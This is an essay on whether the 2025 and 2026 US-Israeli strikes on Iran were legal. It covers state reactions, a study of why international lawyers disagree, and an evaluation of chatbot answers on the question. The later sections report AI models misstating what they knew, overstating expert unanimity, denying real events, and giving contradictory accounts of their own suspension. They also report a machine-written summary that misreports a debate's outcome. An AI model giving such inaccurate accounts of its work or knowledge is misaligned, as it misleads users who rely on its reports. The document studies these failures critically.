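Arguments about what the law is are not always easy to separate from arguments about what it should be. Rubinstein argues in a footnote that a state cannot be required to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch, since such a rule would reward aggression. This is a reason to prefer one rule to another, but Rubinstein presents it as a statement of the existing rule. O'Connell makes a similar complaint about Schmitt's "adaptive interpretation" of Article 51, which she regards as rewriting the article. Yet Dannenbaum and Hamilton note that Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia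 have all advanced the last-chance reading of imminence, so it is more than a scholar's proposal.

### What governments said

Governments were much more divided than the experts, but mostly over whether to support the strikes. The table draws on Shany and Cohen, Just Security's account of 28 February, and the reactions collected in the Israel Democracy Institute's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*.

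| Position | June 2025 | From 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Condemned the strikes or disputed their legality | Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | China, Russia and Spain; later Italy and, in milder terms, France |
| Said they broke the rules but defended them | | Belgium's foreign minister |
| Supported them without giving a legal reason | | Canada, Australia, Ukraine, Albania |
| Affirmed Israel's right to self-defence | United States, France, Germany | United States |
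| Avoided the question of legality | United Kingdom | United Kingdom, France and Germany in their first joint statement; Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand |

Several governments changed their positions within days. France joined the first statement, in which the three European governments said only that they had not taken part and wanted stability. It then criticised the operation's legality, while blaming Iran for the wider escalation. Italy followed Spain in rejecting the operation's legality. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, explained his reticence by saying that a legal classification would have little effect and that this was no time to lecture allies.

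Canada and Australia said they supported the United States in acting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, but neither said that international law allowed the strikes. A model that lists them among the countries that consider the strikes legal misstates their positions.

Many governments also condemned Iran. Its foreign minister had claimed self-defence under Article 51, as L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* reports. The African Union criticised both sides. Dannenbaum and Hamilton consider Iran's attacks on neighbouring states unlawful, as do Shany and Cohen. Writing about 2025, O'Connell went further and judged that even Iran's missile fire at Israel was more punishment than defence.

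### What silence proves

JNS's *War against Iran* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the 2026 strikes "stand as lawful defensive measures" because the Security Council did not challenge them. The Council's March resolution against Iran's attacks on Arab states passed 13–0, with China and Russia abstaining, but it did not address the American and Israeli strikes, and the United States could have vetoed any text that condemned them. The resolution shows how unpopular Iran's attacks were, but it is not evidence either way on whether the earlier strikes were legal.

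An individual government's silence is also weak evidence of its legal view. The government may think the strikes lawful, or it may fear American tariffs, dislike Iran or still be taking legal advice. Britain avoided the question in public, but Finucane writes that it at first restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war it considered illegal. If he is right, it would be a mistake to count Britain's silence as acceptance.

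Condemnation needs the same caution. Shany and Cohen point out that some states that condemned the 2026 operation had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finucane reads too much into European leaders' refusal to join the war, since a government can stay out of a war it considers lawful.

There is little sign that the mild reactions to the strikes are changing customary law, because very few governments have said that they accept the strikes as lawful. The attackers also claim to have followed the existing rules. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that a state which defends its conduct by appealing to an exception confirms the rule, whether or not the exception covers what it did.

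### The strikes under the rival tests

The tests of imminence give the following results, assuming that the force was also necessary and proportionate.

| Test | June 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An attack must have begun | Unlawful, unless earlier Iranian attacks were still under way | Unlawful, with the same exception, which is harder to prove after eight months of ceasefire |
| The attack must be near in time | Unlawful on the public evidence | Unlawful on the public evidence |
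| It must be the last chance to stop an attack | Depends on secret facts about Iran's weapons work and intentions | Unlawful on the facts the United States has given; Israel's claim depends partly on secret facts |
| A grave enough danger suffices | Lawful | Lawful |

Only the last-chance test leaves real doubt about the June 2025 strikes. In the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, the lawyer Federica D'Alessandra says their legality depends on whether Iran was actively assembling a nuclear weapon at the time. Israel says its intelligence showed a critical development in the programme, while O'Connell cites evidence that Iran had not decided to build a bomb. Outsiders cannot settle this. If documents later showed that Iran was assembling a weapon to use against Israel, some lawyers who now call the strikes illegal would have to reconsider, but O'Connell would not, because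 she requires an attack to be under way.

Even if every fact in Sa'ar's letter is true, its legal argument is incomplete. He wrote of the last chance to stop Iran *acquiring* nuclear weapons, but the test concerns the last chance to stop an *attack*. On Schmitt's version, it requires an intention to attack as well as the means. Israel cites decades of Iranian threats to destroy it as proof of that intention. Whether such threats are enough without a plan or an order is a dispute about the rule, which intelligence cannot resolve.

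A verdict on the 2026 strikes depends less on secret information than one on the 2025 strikes. Rubio said that Iran would become too well armed to stop "in about a year or a year and a half", so by his own estimate the United States still had time. Dannenbaum and Hamilton wrote on 9 March that even the attackers' public statements did not describe a last-minute strike. In a letter the next day, Israel came closer to describing one, but said only that the point of no return would come soon, and the bombing of 2025 had already set back the nuclear programme. Hamas had also agreed to a ceasefire in October 2025, which weakened the argument that Israel was still under attack from Iran's allies.

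Rubinstein's argument from an existing conflict does not depend on any of these tests. It can succeed only if Iran was legally responsible for an earlier armed attack, if that attack or a real danger of its renewal had outlasted the ceasefire, and if nothing short of war would have stopped the attack or prevented its renewal. Secret intelligence might help him with the first condition. The ceasefire, Trump's announcement that the war was over and the talks planned for the following week bear on the other two, and all are public.

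## A study of thirty-one lawyers and why they disagree

Selvadurai has worked at Britain's Foreign Office since 1993. He used to assume that every difficult legal question had one correct answer, which the department's lawyers would find if they studied it long enough. He changed his mind after the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, because lawyers he respected disagreed about all three and no court settled the argument. He describes this in *Investigating Law, War and the Penumbra of Uncertainty*, the introduction to his 2022 book, which grew out of a doctoral thesis at King's College London and separates uncertainty about the law from uncertainty about the facts.

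Why lawyers disagree matters to anyone who wants a verdict from an AI model. If they disagree only because they have seen different intelligence, better evidence would settle the question. But if they also disagree because some distrust military force and others don't, a verdict that favors one side may reflect a view about war as well as law.

### Who took part

Between June 2017 and July 2018, Selvadurai emailed 79 international lawyers based in the United Kingdom. Thirty-one took part, of whom sixteen were academics, eight were practising lawyers and seven had worked for governments. He interviewed thirty of the participants, and twenty-three completed some or all of an online survey. He found the lawyers through university websites, the editorial boards of two journals, a legal directory, the attorney general's list of outside counsel, his own colleagues and recommendations from earlier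 participants.

He also analysed British government statements and fifteen pieces by eight influential British scholars, including Brownlie and Greenwood, on Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. He added the majority rulings and twenty-eight separate or dissenting opinions in three International Court of Justice cases: *Nicaragua*, the dispute between Congo and Uganda, and a 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank.

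Selvadurai picked participants for their expertise and influence, a method called purposive sampling, and does not claim to measure British legal opinion. His caution is justified, because in a survey of twenty-three people, one changed answer moves the result by more than four percentage points. The forty-eight lawyers who did not take part are a bigger problem. Suppose twenty of the thirty-one participants, or 65 percent, accepted some rule. The share among all seventy-nine lawyers could then be anywhere from 25 to 86 percent, depending on what the others think. The study is much better evidence of how lawyers reason than of how many hold each view.

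### A boundary without a sharp line

Selvadurai asked the participants about five justifications for force that the UN Charter does not clearly settle: anticipatory self-defence, pre-emptive self-defence, self-defence against armed groups, humanitarian intervention, and force to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The chapter *Uncertainty about Law in the Jus Ad Bellum* (2022) reports that their answers showed the kinds of vagueness that philosophers find in ordinary words such as "bald" or "heap".

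Lawyers learn the rules on force from plain examples. If Norland sends tanks to annex a province of Sudria, the invasion is obviously illegal. But in many modern wars, the government using force says it is stopping terrorists or a massacre, so lawyers have to decide how closely the new case resembles the examples they learned from.

They also apply several tests that overlap but don't match exactly. Norland's raid on the submarines in harbour, for example, passed the last-chance test but failed the test of nearness in time. Selvadurai describes this with a term from philosophy, "supervaluationism", the theory that a vague statement is true only if it is true on every acceptable way of making its terms precise. On this approach, a raid that passes every accepted test is lawful, and one that fails them all is unlawful. A raid that passes some and fails others falls between the two.

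Even a single test can leave doubt, because terms such as "imminent" are matters of degree. An attack due in ten minutes is imminent and one due in ten years is not, but no exact minute separates them. Selvadurai calls the range in between a "penumbra of uncertainty", a phrase he takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

None of this proves that hard cases have no right answer. Selvadurai uses "hard case" for any case that causes significant disagreement among lawyers and states, whether the law gives no answer or some of them have misread it. He notes that the two usually look identical from the outside. He says that most cases are clear and that disputed ones are marginal. A study that deliberately picks controversial cases can't show how often the law is uncertain.

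### Different answers on the same facts

Lawyers who judge a real strike may rely on different evidence. Selvadurai (2022) reduced this problem in *Uncertainty about Facts in the Jus Ad Bellum* by giving survey participants four fictional conflicts. One involved anticipatory self-defence, one could count as either anticipatory or pre-emptive, one concerned an armed group, and one concerned a humanitarian intervention. Opinions still varied, although everyone had read the same facts.

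The lawyers disagree partly because the legal tests require forecasts. To decide whether Norland needs to bomb Sudria's launchers, a lawyer has to estimate what Sudria will do if Norland waits and whether talks would stop it. To judge proportionality, the lawyer also has to estimate how much harm the bombing would cause and how much it would prevent. Norland will either bomb or wait, so nobody can later check the estimate for the option it didn't choose. The International Court's rules of evidence help with disputed facts, but Selvadurai finds no advice in them on making such forecasts.

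The fictional conflicts have their own weakness, because a short story leaves gaps that readers fill from experience. One lawyer may imagine a dictator who always bluffs, while another imagines one who has attacked before. The lawyers may therefore still disagree partly about facts that they supplied themselves.

### Two ways of reading, two views of force

Selvadurai looked for patterns behind the disagreements. He calls lawyers who keep close to the Charter's words "formalists", and those who give more weight to its purposes and later developments "dynamists". He also distinguishes "pacificists", who expect force to do more harm than good, from "interventionists", who think it is more often the least bad choice. Restrictivists tend to be formalists and pacificists, and expansionists tend to be dynamists and interventionists.

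| Question | Restrictivists tend to think | Expansionists tend to think |
|---|---|---|
| How should one read the Charter? | By the ordinary meaning of its words | In the light of its purposes and of other law |
| How much has the law changed since 1945? | Little | A good deal |
| What proves a new customary rule? | Overwhelming practice and explicitly legal statements | Less practice and a wider range of statements |
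| Who decides when the law is unclear? | Only the Security Council may authorise force | States and other bodies have some discretion |
| What does force without clear Council approval usually achieve? | More harm than it prevents | Often less harm than it prevents |
| Why do states use such force? | Self-interest | Self-interest, but sometimes common interests too |

The first four rows concern the law. The last two are beliefs about politics and war, which Selvadurai calls "extra-legal". These beliefs can still affect a legal answer through the forecasts. Two lawyers may agree that force must be necessary, but if one thinks bombing campaigns nearly always make things worse, they will probably disagree about whether a particular campaign is necessary.

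A lawyer who has studied thirty air campaigns and found that most failed has good reason to doubt the next one. That doubt becomes bias when the lawyer demands firm evidence that a strike will work but accepts a guess that diplomacy will.

The study also cannot show which belief came first. A dislike of war may lead someone to read the Charter narrowly, but a lawyer who has argued for twenty years that the Charter forbids most wars may come to think those wars were unwise. Selvadurai reports correlations between categories he devised himself, in a small group of lawyers.

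### Lawyers who accept rules they dislike

Lawyers sometimes reach legal conclusions that conflict with their political or ethical views, and these exceptions are the best evidence that legal reasoning has some independent influence. Selvadurai (2022), in *Competing Strategic Cultures of Law*, found that most interventionists accept some legal prohibitions they believe to be politically or ethically wrong. Many, for example, accept that the law forbids humanitarian intervention even where they think it would be justified. Most pacificists likewise accept some legal justifications for force that they condemn on other grounds. Some accept that anticipatory self-defence is lawful despite their misgivings.

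Methods of interpretation do not match the two camps neatly either. According to Selvadurai (2022), in *Competing Interpretive Cultures of War*, expansionists sometimes made formalist arguments and restrictivists sometimes made dynamist ones. Britain's case for invading Iraq, for example, was a formalist argument that relied heavily on the word "consider" in a Security Council resolution.

Selvadurai concludes that political and ethical intuitions shape legal opinions without wholly determining them. He thinks they matter most where the law is very unclear, where the facts and forecasts are especially contestable, or where the obvious reading would lead to an extremely unacceptable result. King's College London's *Call for Papers* (2025), for a workshop on the same subject, goes further, saying that international lawyers "necessarily and inevitably" rely on politics, ethics and strategy in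 hard cases. This reliance may be inevitable for forecasts, which nobody can make from legal texts alone. But that does not mean every lawyer's conclusion matches their politics, and Selvadurai's participants are evidence against that.

As a remedy, he proposes a method from risk management and intelligence analysis. Advisers would write out several readings of the law and the facts, forecast what might follow from each choice, and estimate the risk that the justification fails or that force causes unacceptable harm. He tries the method on Kosovo and Afghanistan. He recognises that a government could use it to go ahead with a plainly unlawful war because nobody was likely to challenge it in court, so he wants lawyers to combine it with professional judgement. The method would make forecasts easier to criticise, but it would not remove the need for someone to make them.

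### Experiments on proportionality

Larger experiments have tested how experts apply a related rule from the law on how wars must be fought. Under this rule, an attack on a military target is unlawful if it would cause excessive civilian harm compared with the military advantage. This test differs from proportionality in self-defence, but it also requires lawyers to weigh things that have no common unit.

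*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2016) reports an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged targeted killings of suspected terrorists. The researchers varied the facts that should matter under the legal test and compared two versions of that test. One version covers only whether the benefits justify the harm, while the fuller one begins with whether the killing would serve its purpose and whether a less harmful method would do.

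The experts' judgements responded to the facts but also varied with their ideological preferences. The researchers found no sign that people distorted the information they read. Hawks and doves both seem to become more doubtful about a strike when it threatens more bystanders, but they start with different levels of doubt. Both results held under either version of the test, so the extra steps did not remove the influence of ideology. The evidence about ideology is weaker than the evidence about facts, because the researchers could vary the facts but not the experts' political outlook.

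De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, gave the same two military scenarios to 289 academics from eleven countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. By their definition, reliable experts should roughly agree with one another, respond to relevant changes in the facts, and ignore irrelevant ones, such as the order of the scenarios or a number mentioned beforehand.

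The academics and officers responded well to relevant facts, unlike the public, but they disagreed about how many civilian deaths were too many. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* also describes large differences between Americans and non-Americans, among both academics and officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, but this finding comes from questionnaire answers and is not evidence of how either army fights.

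Experts who disagree this widely can still agree on some cases. One who would accept five deaths and one who would accept twenty disagree about a strike that would kill ten, but both would reject a strike that would kill two hundred. A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, concludes that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. That goes too far if it means that they can't judge any case.

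Selvadurai chose lawyers based in one country, which he argues made it less likely that national legal systems explained their disagreements. That is reasonable, but his interviews could therefore miss disagreements that appear only between countries.

### Who counts as an expert

Whether "most experts think the strike was illegal" is true depends on who counts as an expert. The term could cover every professor of international law, or only the few who specialise in the use of force. It could also include military lawyers and foreign ministry advisers, who know more about operations and intelligence but may have defended their own government's wars.

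Small panels make the problem worse. In 2002 the Crimes of War Project asked five prominent experts about pre-emptive self-defence, and their opinions were divided. Replacing one of the five could have changed the majority. Two people who accept the same rule could also give opposite answers if they use "pre-emptive" in different senses.

Selvadurai's participants came from ten countries: Australia, Canada, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the former Yugoslavia. None came from Africa, Latin America, or South or East Asia. Selvadurai acknowledges that his focus on English-language sources and lawyers may limit how widely his conclusions apply. The Court opinions partly make up for this, because the twenty-two judges who wrote separately came from nineteen countries, including Brazil, Egypt, India and Nigeria. But the Court has left open whether a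 state may strike first against an imminent attack, so the opinions are of little help on that question.

Other claims about expert opinion have the same limit. The Chatham House principles came from a group in Britain, Deeks made her estimate in an Oxford handbook, and Shany and Cohen reported their "broad consensus" on Iran in an American journal. The Non-Aligned Movement reads Article 51 restrictively, so a wider count might well give a different result on anticipatory self-defence. In O'Connell, Tams and Tladi (2019), three scholars with different backgrounds examine the same question about self-defence, which is one way to widen the discussion, though that book is also in English.

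An AI model that learns mainly from English text is likely to inherit this imbalance. It may also overestimate how many lawyers hold a view if a few of them write about it often, because colleagues who publish nothing leave no text to learn from. A claim such as "most international lawyers who have published in English on the 2026 strikes call them unlawful" is narrower than "experts agree", and easier to defend.

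### A hundred signatures, perhaps five opinions

Even an accurate count can exaggerate the evidence, because experts learn from one another. Selvadurai describes groups of lawyers who share assumptions without planning to, often because of their training and colleagues. If a shared assumption is wrong, everyone in the group may repeat the mistake.

A standard formula shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose *n* experts are equally reliable, and *r* measures how closely their errors go together, from 0 if the errors are unrelated to 1 if everyone makes the same mistake. Their average opinion is then about as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. With a hundred experts and an *r* of 0.2, that is fewer than five. The 0.2 is invented, and a lawyer's view of a rule is not a measurement, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it shows why the hundredth signature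 on a letter adds little when the signatories tend to make the same mistakes.

Agreement alone does not show that experts share an error. Doctors who trained together may all recommend the same drug because it works. The defenders of the Iran strikes are not independent of one another either, since several come from military law.

The field is also small, so the same people appear more than once in the evidence. The participants Selvadurai names include Marko Milanovic, who called the 2026 strikes "clearly illegal", and Christian Tams, who co-wrote the 2019 book. Dapo Akande took part in the research and also examined the thesis. This overlap is not improper, but someone who treats a survey, a letter and a newspaper quotation as three separate signs of expert opinion may be counting one person three times.

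When lawyers with different outlooks agree, a shared school is less able to explain their agreement. Schmitt's finding against an American attack on Iran in 2026 therefore strengthens the case against the strikes more than another restrictivist's would. A restrictivist's defence of the strikes would likewise strengthen the case for them more than another expansionist's.

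## Six AI models asked whether the 2026 strikes were illegal

On the AI Roundtable, a website run by the software company Opper, a visitor types a question, sets the possible answers and picks the AI models that will vote. One visitor asked about the war on Iran: *Is the recent us Israeli attack illegal according to international law?* Five of the six models chose "Maybe": OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web before it answers, chose "Yes".

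According to Wunderlich's *About the AI Roundtable*, each model answers alone, without instructions from the site about how to behave, and gives a vote with a short explanation. The exchange has no date, but the forum user felix089 (2026) announced the site in *Show HN* on 24 March 2026, so the vote probably took place more than three weeks into the war.

Another model then wrote a summary, which describes the five as having "retreated into legal caution" on a contested issue. The five models' explanations show that they had not weighed the arguments about Iran and found them too close to call, though anyone who read only the summary would assume they had.

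### Why five models chose "Maybe"

| Model | Event it had in mind | Reasons for its vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | None | The facts are missing |
| Kimi K2.5 | None | The question is vague and the facts are missing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None named, but its examples concern the Palestinian territories | The question is vague, the law is disputed and only a court can decide |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | The law is disputed and no court has ruled |
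| Grok 4.1 Fast | Israel's October 2024 strikes on Iran, or the war in Gaza | The law is disputed and no court has ruled |
| Sonar Pro (voted "Yes") | The strikes that began on 28 February 2026 | Iran had not attacked and was not about to, and experts agree |

None of the five had identified the strikes. Claude mentioned a prolonged military occupation and South Africa's genocide case against Israel, neither of which has much to do with the February strikes on Iran. Gemini wrote that there was "no universally accepted consensus" about recent military actions, but it never named an action, so it cannot have been reporting what lawyers think about those strikes.

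A model may answer "Maybe" because it lacks information about what happened, or because it has that information and experts disagree. If it can't tell which attack the user means, it should ask the user or look it up. If it has identified the attack and lawyers disagree about it, more searching may not settle anything, and the model should set out who holds which view. One way to tell the two cases apart is to look for details that fit only this event, such as a date, the attackers' stated grounds or the name of a lawyer who defends them. Claude's answer has so few of these details that it would need almost no changes if the United States and Israel had bombed Yemen instead.

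The answers from GPT-5.4 and Kimi at least listed what information was missing. For GPT-5.4, this was who had been attacked, where and on what claimed legal basis. Its answer also listed consent, Security Council authorisation and self-defence as possible justifications, which is a good start on a conditional verdict. In an ordinary conversation, either model could have requested clarification about which attack the user meant, but the poll had only one round.

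The absence of a court ruling is a poor reason for "Maybe". Claude wrote that definitive legal determinations "require formal adjudication", which is true if "definitive" means binding. But a court may never rule on these strikes, and the South African case could not provide that ruling because it rests on the Genocide Convention. Claude's standard would also prevent a model from saying that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was illegal.

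Claude and Gemini also conflated the law on starting a war with the law on fighting one. Both raised harm to civilians, which matters mainly under the second. Kimi separated the two and named each.

### "Unanimously" and "no consensus"

Sonar Pro wrongly wrote that expert analyses "unanimously" found the attacks manifestly illegal. Dunlap, Corn, Kittrie and Watkin had defended the strikes, and so had the British barrister Natasha Hausdorff in *The Legal Case for the Iran Attack*, an episode of the podcast Boundless Insights. DW reported that legal experts found it unclear whether the Iranian threat was immediate enough for self-defence. None of Sonar Pro's search results supported legality, and it inferred from this that no expert did.

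It also made two legal mistakes. It cited the *Nicaragua* judgment on whether the attack was imminent, an issue the Court expressly left open. It also cited Article 2(7) of the Charter as a possible justification, but that article restrains the UN from intervening in countries' domestic affairs and has no bearing on when one state may bomb another.

Grok's statement that there was "no universal consensus" on the legality of the 2026 strikes is literally true but useless, because it would be true whether one lawyer dissented or half of them did. It also leaves out the "broad consensus" on illegality that Shany and Cohen reported in Just Security. The more than a hundred experts who signed the letter that Globeistan reproduced included former government legal advisers and former military lawyers, so the majority is not limited to academics.

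Gemini made a more serious error than Grok. It set "some legal scholars", human rights organisations and nations against the attacking governments, without indicating how opinion divided among people who were not parties to the war. This presented the Iran debate with false balance. Sonar Pro overstated the agreement among experts, but changing "unanimously" to "mostly" would correct its sentence, whereas Gemini's would need rewriting.

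### The same models, asked in other words

Visitors asked the same six models similar questions in other sessions. In Opper's *Is the attack on Iran illegal?*, the models could apparently answer only "Yes" or "No". Opper's *Is operation epic fury legal under international law* used the American name for the 2026 operation.

| Question | Votes | What the models knew of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Is the recent US–Israeli attack illegal? | 5 maybe, 1 illegal | Only Sonar Pro identified it |
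| Is the attack on Iran illegal? | 4 illegal, 2 not illegal | Grok assumed October 2024, and no other model named an attack |
| Is Operation Epic Fury legal? | 6 not legal | Claude, Grok and Gemini did not recognise the name |

GPT-5.4 cited missing facts all three times. When it could choose "Maybe", it wrote that a categorical yes or no would overstate what anyone could conclude. Without that option, it wrote that the "strongest legal default" was illegality. Grok's answers changed in a similar way. In the session where it guessed that the question referred to October 2024 or Gaza, it described the legality of Israeli action as contested. When it settled on October 2024, it called the strikes lawful and presented statements by the United States, Israel's ally, as the view of "neutral observers".

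All six models gave the same verdict on Operation Epic Fury, but some of their reasoning was very odd. Gemini denied that the operation existed and considered two others with similar names, the invasion of Grenada in 1983 and the battle of Fallujah in 2004. Kimi counted the aggressive name as evidence that the operation might have endangered civilians. Wunderlich claims that agreement among five leading models is a stronger signal than any single answer. That is true only if the models don't share the same gap in their knowledge, and most of the models here shared one.

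The models shared a rule about the burden of proof. They could defend it in a debate on the Iran question, also titled *Is the attack on Iran illegal?*, in which each read the others' answers before voting again. GPT-5.4 wrote that when a question leaves out the details, the burden falls on whoever claims that the attack was legal. A state that relies on self-defence does have to justify it with evidence, but a user who leaves that evidence out of a short question has not shown that the state lacks it. By the same reasoning, a model would have to call the American-led campaign to free Kuwait in 1991 illegal whenever the user didn't mention that the Security Council had authorised it. The rule supports a conditional answer, that an attack on Iran is illegal unless a recognised exception applies.

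All six models kept their votes in the debate. The machine-written summary nevertheless reports that Claude and GPT-5.4 "successfully swayed the group".

Newer models were no better at recognising that a war had begun. In Opper's *Is the Iran war justified?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all voted "No", and GPT-5.5 wrote that there was no basis for a conflict with Iran "at present", as though none had begun. The question is also broader than legality. Six older models gave the same unanimous "No" in Opper's *Do you think Trump & Netanyahu's recent 2026 attacks on Iran are justifiable?*. Claude Opus 4.6 told the user that the question contained a false premise. Gemini described its vote as a "technical placeholder" that the format required, so that vote should not be counted as an opinion.

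These sessions are weak evidence of what chatbots tell people who ask about the strikes. Each model answered only once, whereas Wunderlich's earlier test of a question about a car wash ran every model ten times. The visitors who wrote the questions also chose the answer options, and Opper built the site partly to show off its own product. The developers have since replaced the models in the main exchange. The models' explanations are more useful than the vote totals because they show how a model can vote on an event it has no information about.

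### When a model does not look

A model's training text stops at a certain date, so the model can report later events only if someone supplies the information or it searches for it. Within hours of American forces capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid and got the reply "That didn't happen." Two days after the raid, the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, asked the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) infers that the error came from the automatic decision about when to search, because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly.

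Perplexity's chatbot told Wired that claims of an invasion probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". That answer is worse than "I don't know" because it may persuade a well-informed user that someone has fooled them. Claude's "false premise" response about the attacks on Iran carries the same risk.

Searching does not always turn up relevant material. Sonar Pro found the February strikes in the main exchange. But when the question was "Is the attack on Iran illegal?", its search returned only documentation for JSON, a data format, probably because the site has models reply in that format. It then voted that the attack was not illegal, saying it had no evidence of an attack. For the question about Operation Epic Fury, it found articles about whether the president needed Congress's approval under American law. It told the user that these did not match the question, but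 still voted.

By 2026 the better chatbots could usually find the news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a February audit of six commercial products. The best answered more than 90 percent of questions about same-day news correctly, but the products were less reliable when a question contained a mistaken premise. Models can also use news that is supplied to them. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) gave models dated reports about the Iran conflict and asked for forecasts. Kimi K2.5, which could not identify the attack Opper's visitor was asking about, quoted Iranian officials and put the chance that Iran would retaliate against American strikes at 85 to 90 percent.

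### Larger tests of nearby questions

Nobody appears to have systematically tested chatbots on whether the Iran strikes were legal. The closest studies measure other things, but several are relevant to how much to trust a single answer.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to questions about politics, foreign affairs and everyday matters. The company graded the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with its panel of experts 86 percent of the time. The judges found a factual error in about 30 percent of the answers and a failure of neutrality in almost a quarter. ChatGPT agreed with one prompt that voter ID laws protect democracy and with another that they threaten it. Of the answers on foreign policy, 35 percent cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state. This matters for questions about a war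 because a state news agency will usually present its government's legal case as the law.

The user's language and location may also change the answer. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, compared 800 chatbot answers in English and Persian about antisemitism and the Iran war. It found that ChatGPT often answered clearly in English and more vaguely in Persian. The Israeli company Whitebox sent ChatGPT identical questions about Gaza, self-defence and international law from Israel, the United States, Turkey and Spain. ChatGPT's framing differed between countries, according to Ynet's *Ask ChatGPT about Israel — your location may change the answer*. Whitebox tracks how brands and countries appear in AI answers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the answers vary.

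*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 3,117 answers on 24 disputed issues, including the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. One of its questions is whether China's position in the South China Sea is "justified", which a model could interpret as either a legal or a moral question.

### Grok, Gaza and a brief suspension

A model that gives a verdict may later drop it, and outsiders may never learn why. On 11 August 2025, X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after it told users that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. Whether a state is committing genocide is a separate legal question from whether it may go to war.

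When the account returned, Grok told users that X had suspended it for those posts. It cited the International Court of Justice, UN experts, Amnesty International and the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem. Amnesty and B'Tselem had accused Israel of genocide, which Israel denies, but the Court had not decided whether Israel was committing genocide. In January 2024 the Court found that some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians were plausible and ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocide.

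Grok also gave other explanations. Gizmodo counted at least three that contradicted one another, including one that xAI had removed "inappropriate posts" and added safeguards against hate speech. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Neither company gave an official reason, and X's press office did not immediately answer questions from The Hill.

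Musk was probably right that Grok didn't know why it was suspended, since a chatbot has no special access to decisions about its own account and can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. But that doesn't show that the suspension was an accident. The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) reports that Grok had already called the war a genocide in March, which is a small reason to doubt that the word alone led to the suspension in August.

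Grok's answer then changed. It now said that the Court had found a "plausible" risk of genocide, that intent was unproven, and that war crimes were likely, though debate continued, according to Arab News' *xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks* (2025). This was closer to the Court's order than the earlier answer, which cited "ICJ findings" of genocide, but it still confused a plausible right to protection with a plausible accusation. xAI may have changed Grok's instructions, or users may have worded their questions differently. Someone who asked only after the suspension would have seen no sign that Grok had given a definite answer a few days earlier.

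## Does the answer change when the countries are swapped?

If a model calls Norland's raid on Sudria's missile base illegal, it should also call the raid illegal when Sudria carries it out against Norland on the same facts. Researchers can measure this even-handedness without knowing the right legal answer. They ask a question, swap the countries' names, ask again and compare the replies.

In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of 109 historical events, each with rival accounts from two countries, and asked which account was correct. GPT-4o-mini preferred the American account to the Chinese one 81 percent of the time. When the researchers put each country's name on the other's account, the model rejected both accounts in 43 percent of the US-China cases, compared with 7 percent when the names were correct. But swapping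 the names can make both accounts false, so some of those rejections may have been right. A fairer test needs events in which either country could have played either part.

### The same scenario with the names exchanged

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, August 2026) runs such a test on invented events. It uses 61 scenario templates with blanks for an aggressor and a target. In one, a country's forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians die. One version names Russia as the attacker and Ukraine as the victim, and the other reverses them. Every scenario takes place in 2028 in towns with names like "Eastville", so only the countries differ between versions.

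Twenty-eight templates describe war crimes, nineteen crimes against humanity, six genocide and three violations of maritime law. Only five concern aggression, the crime of starting an illegal war. The results therefore mostly concern the law on how states must fight, and are weaker evidence about *jus ad bellum*, the law on when states may use force.

The researchers filled the templates with 32 pairs of countries. Eight pairs have fought since 2020, such as Russia and Ukraine, and eight are in political tension, such as China and Taiwan. The other sixteen are controls, of which eight are real pairs without a notable recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and eight are fictional, such as Estrygon and Barataria. A model's training data contains nothing about the foreign policy of the fictional countries, so if the model's two replies about a fictional pair differ, the cause is probably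 general inconsistency rather than political preference.

Each prompt gave the model one of four tasks: classify the act under international law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the aggressor, or argue for the target. The seven models came from the United States, Europe and China, and all were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. Each answered 800 pairs of prompts, for a total of 5,600 pairs of answers.

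### How a pair gets its score

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two replies on five dimensions and scored the difference on each from 0 to 3. A 1 means a small difference with the same conclusions, a 2 means a difference that changes the emphasis, and a 3 means a substantial difference, such as opposite legal conclusions on identical facts.

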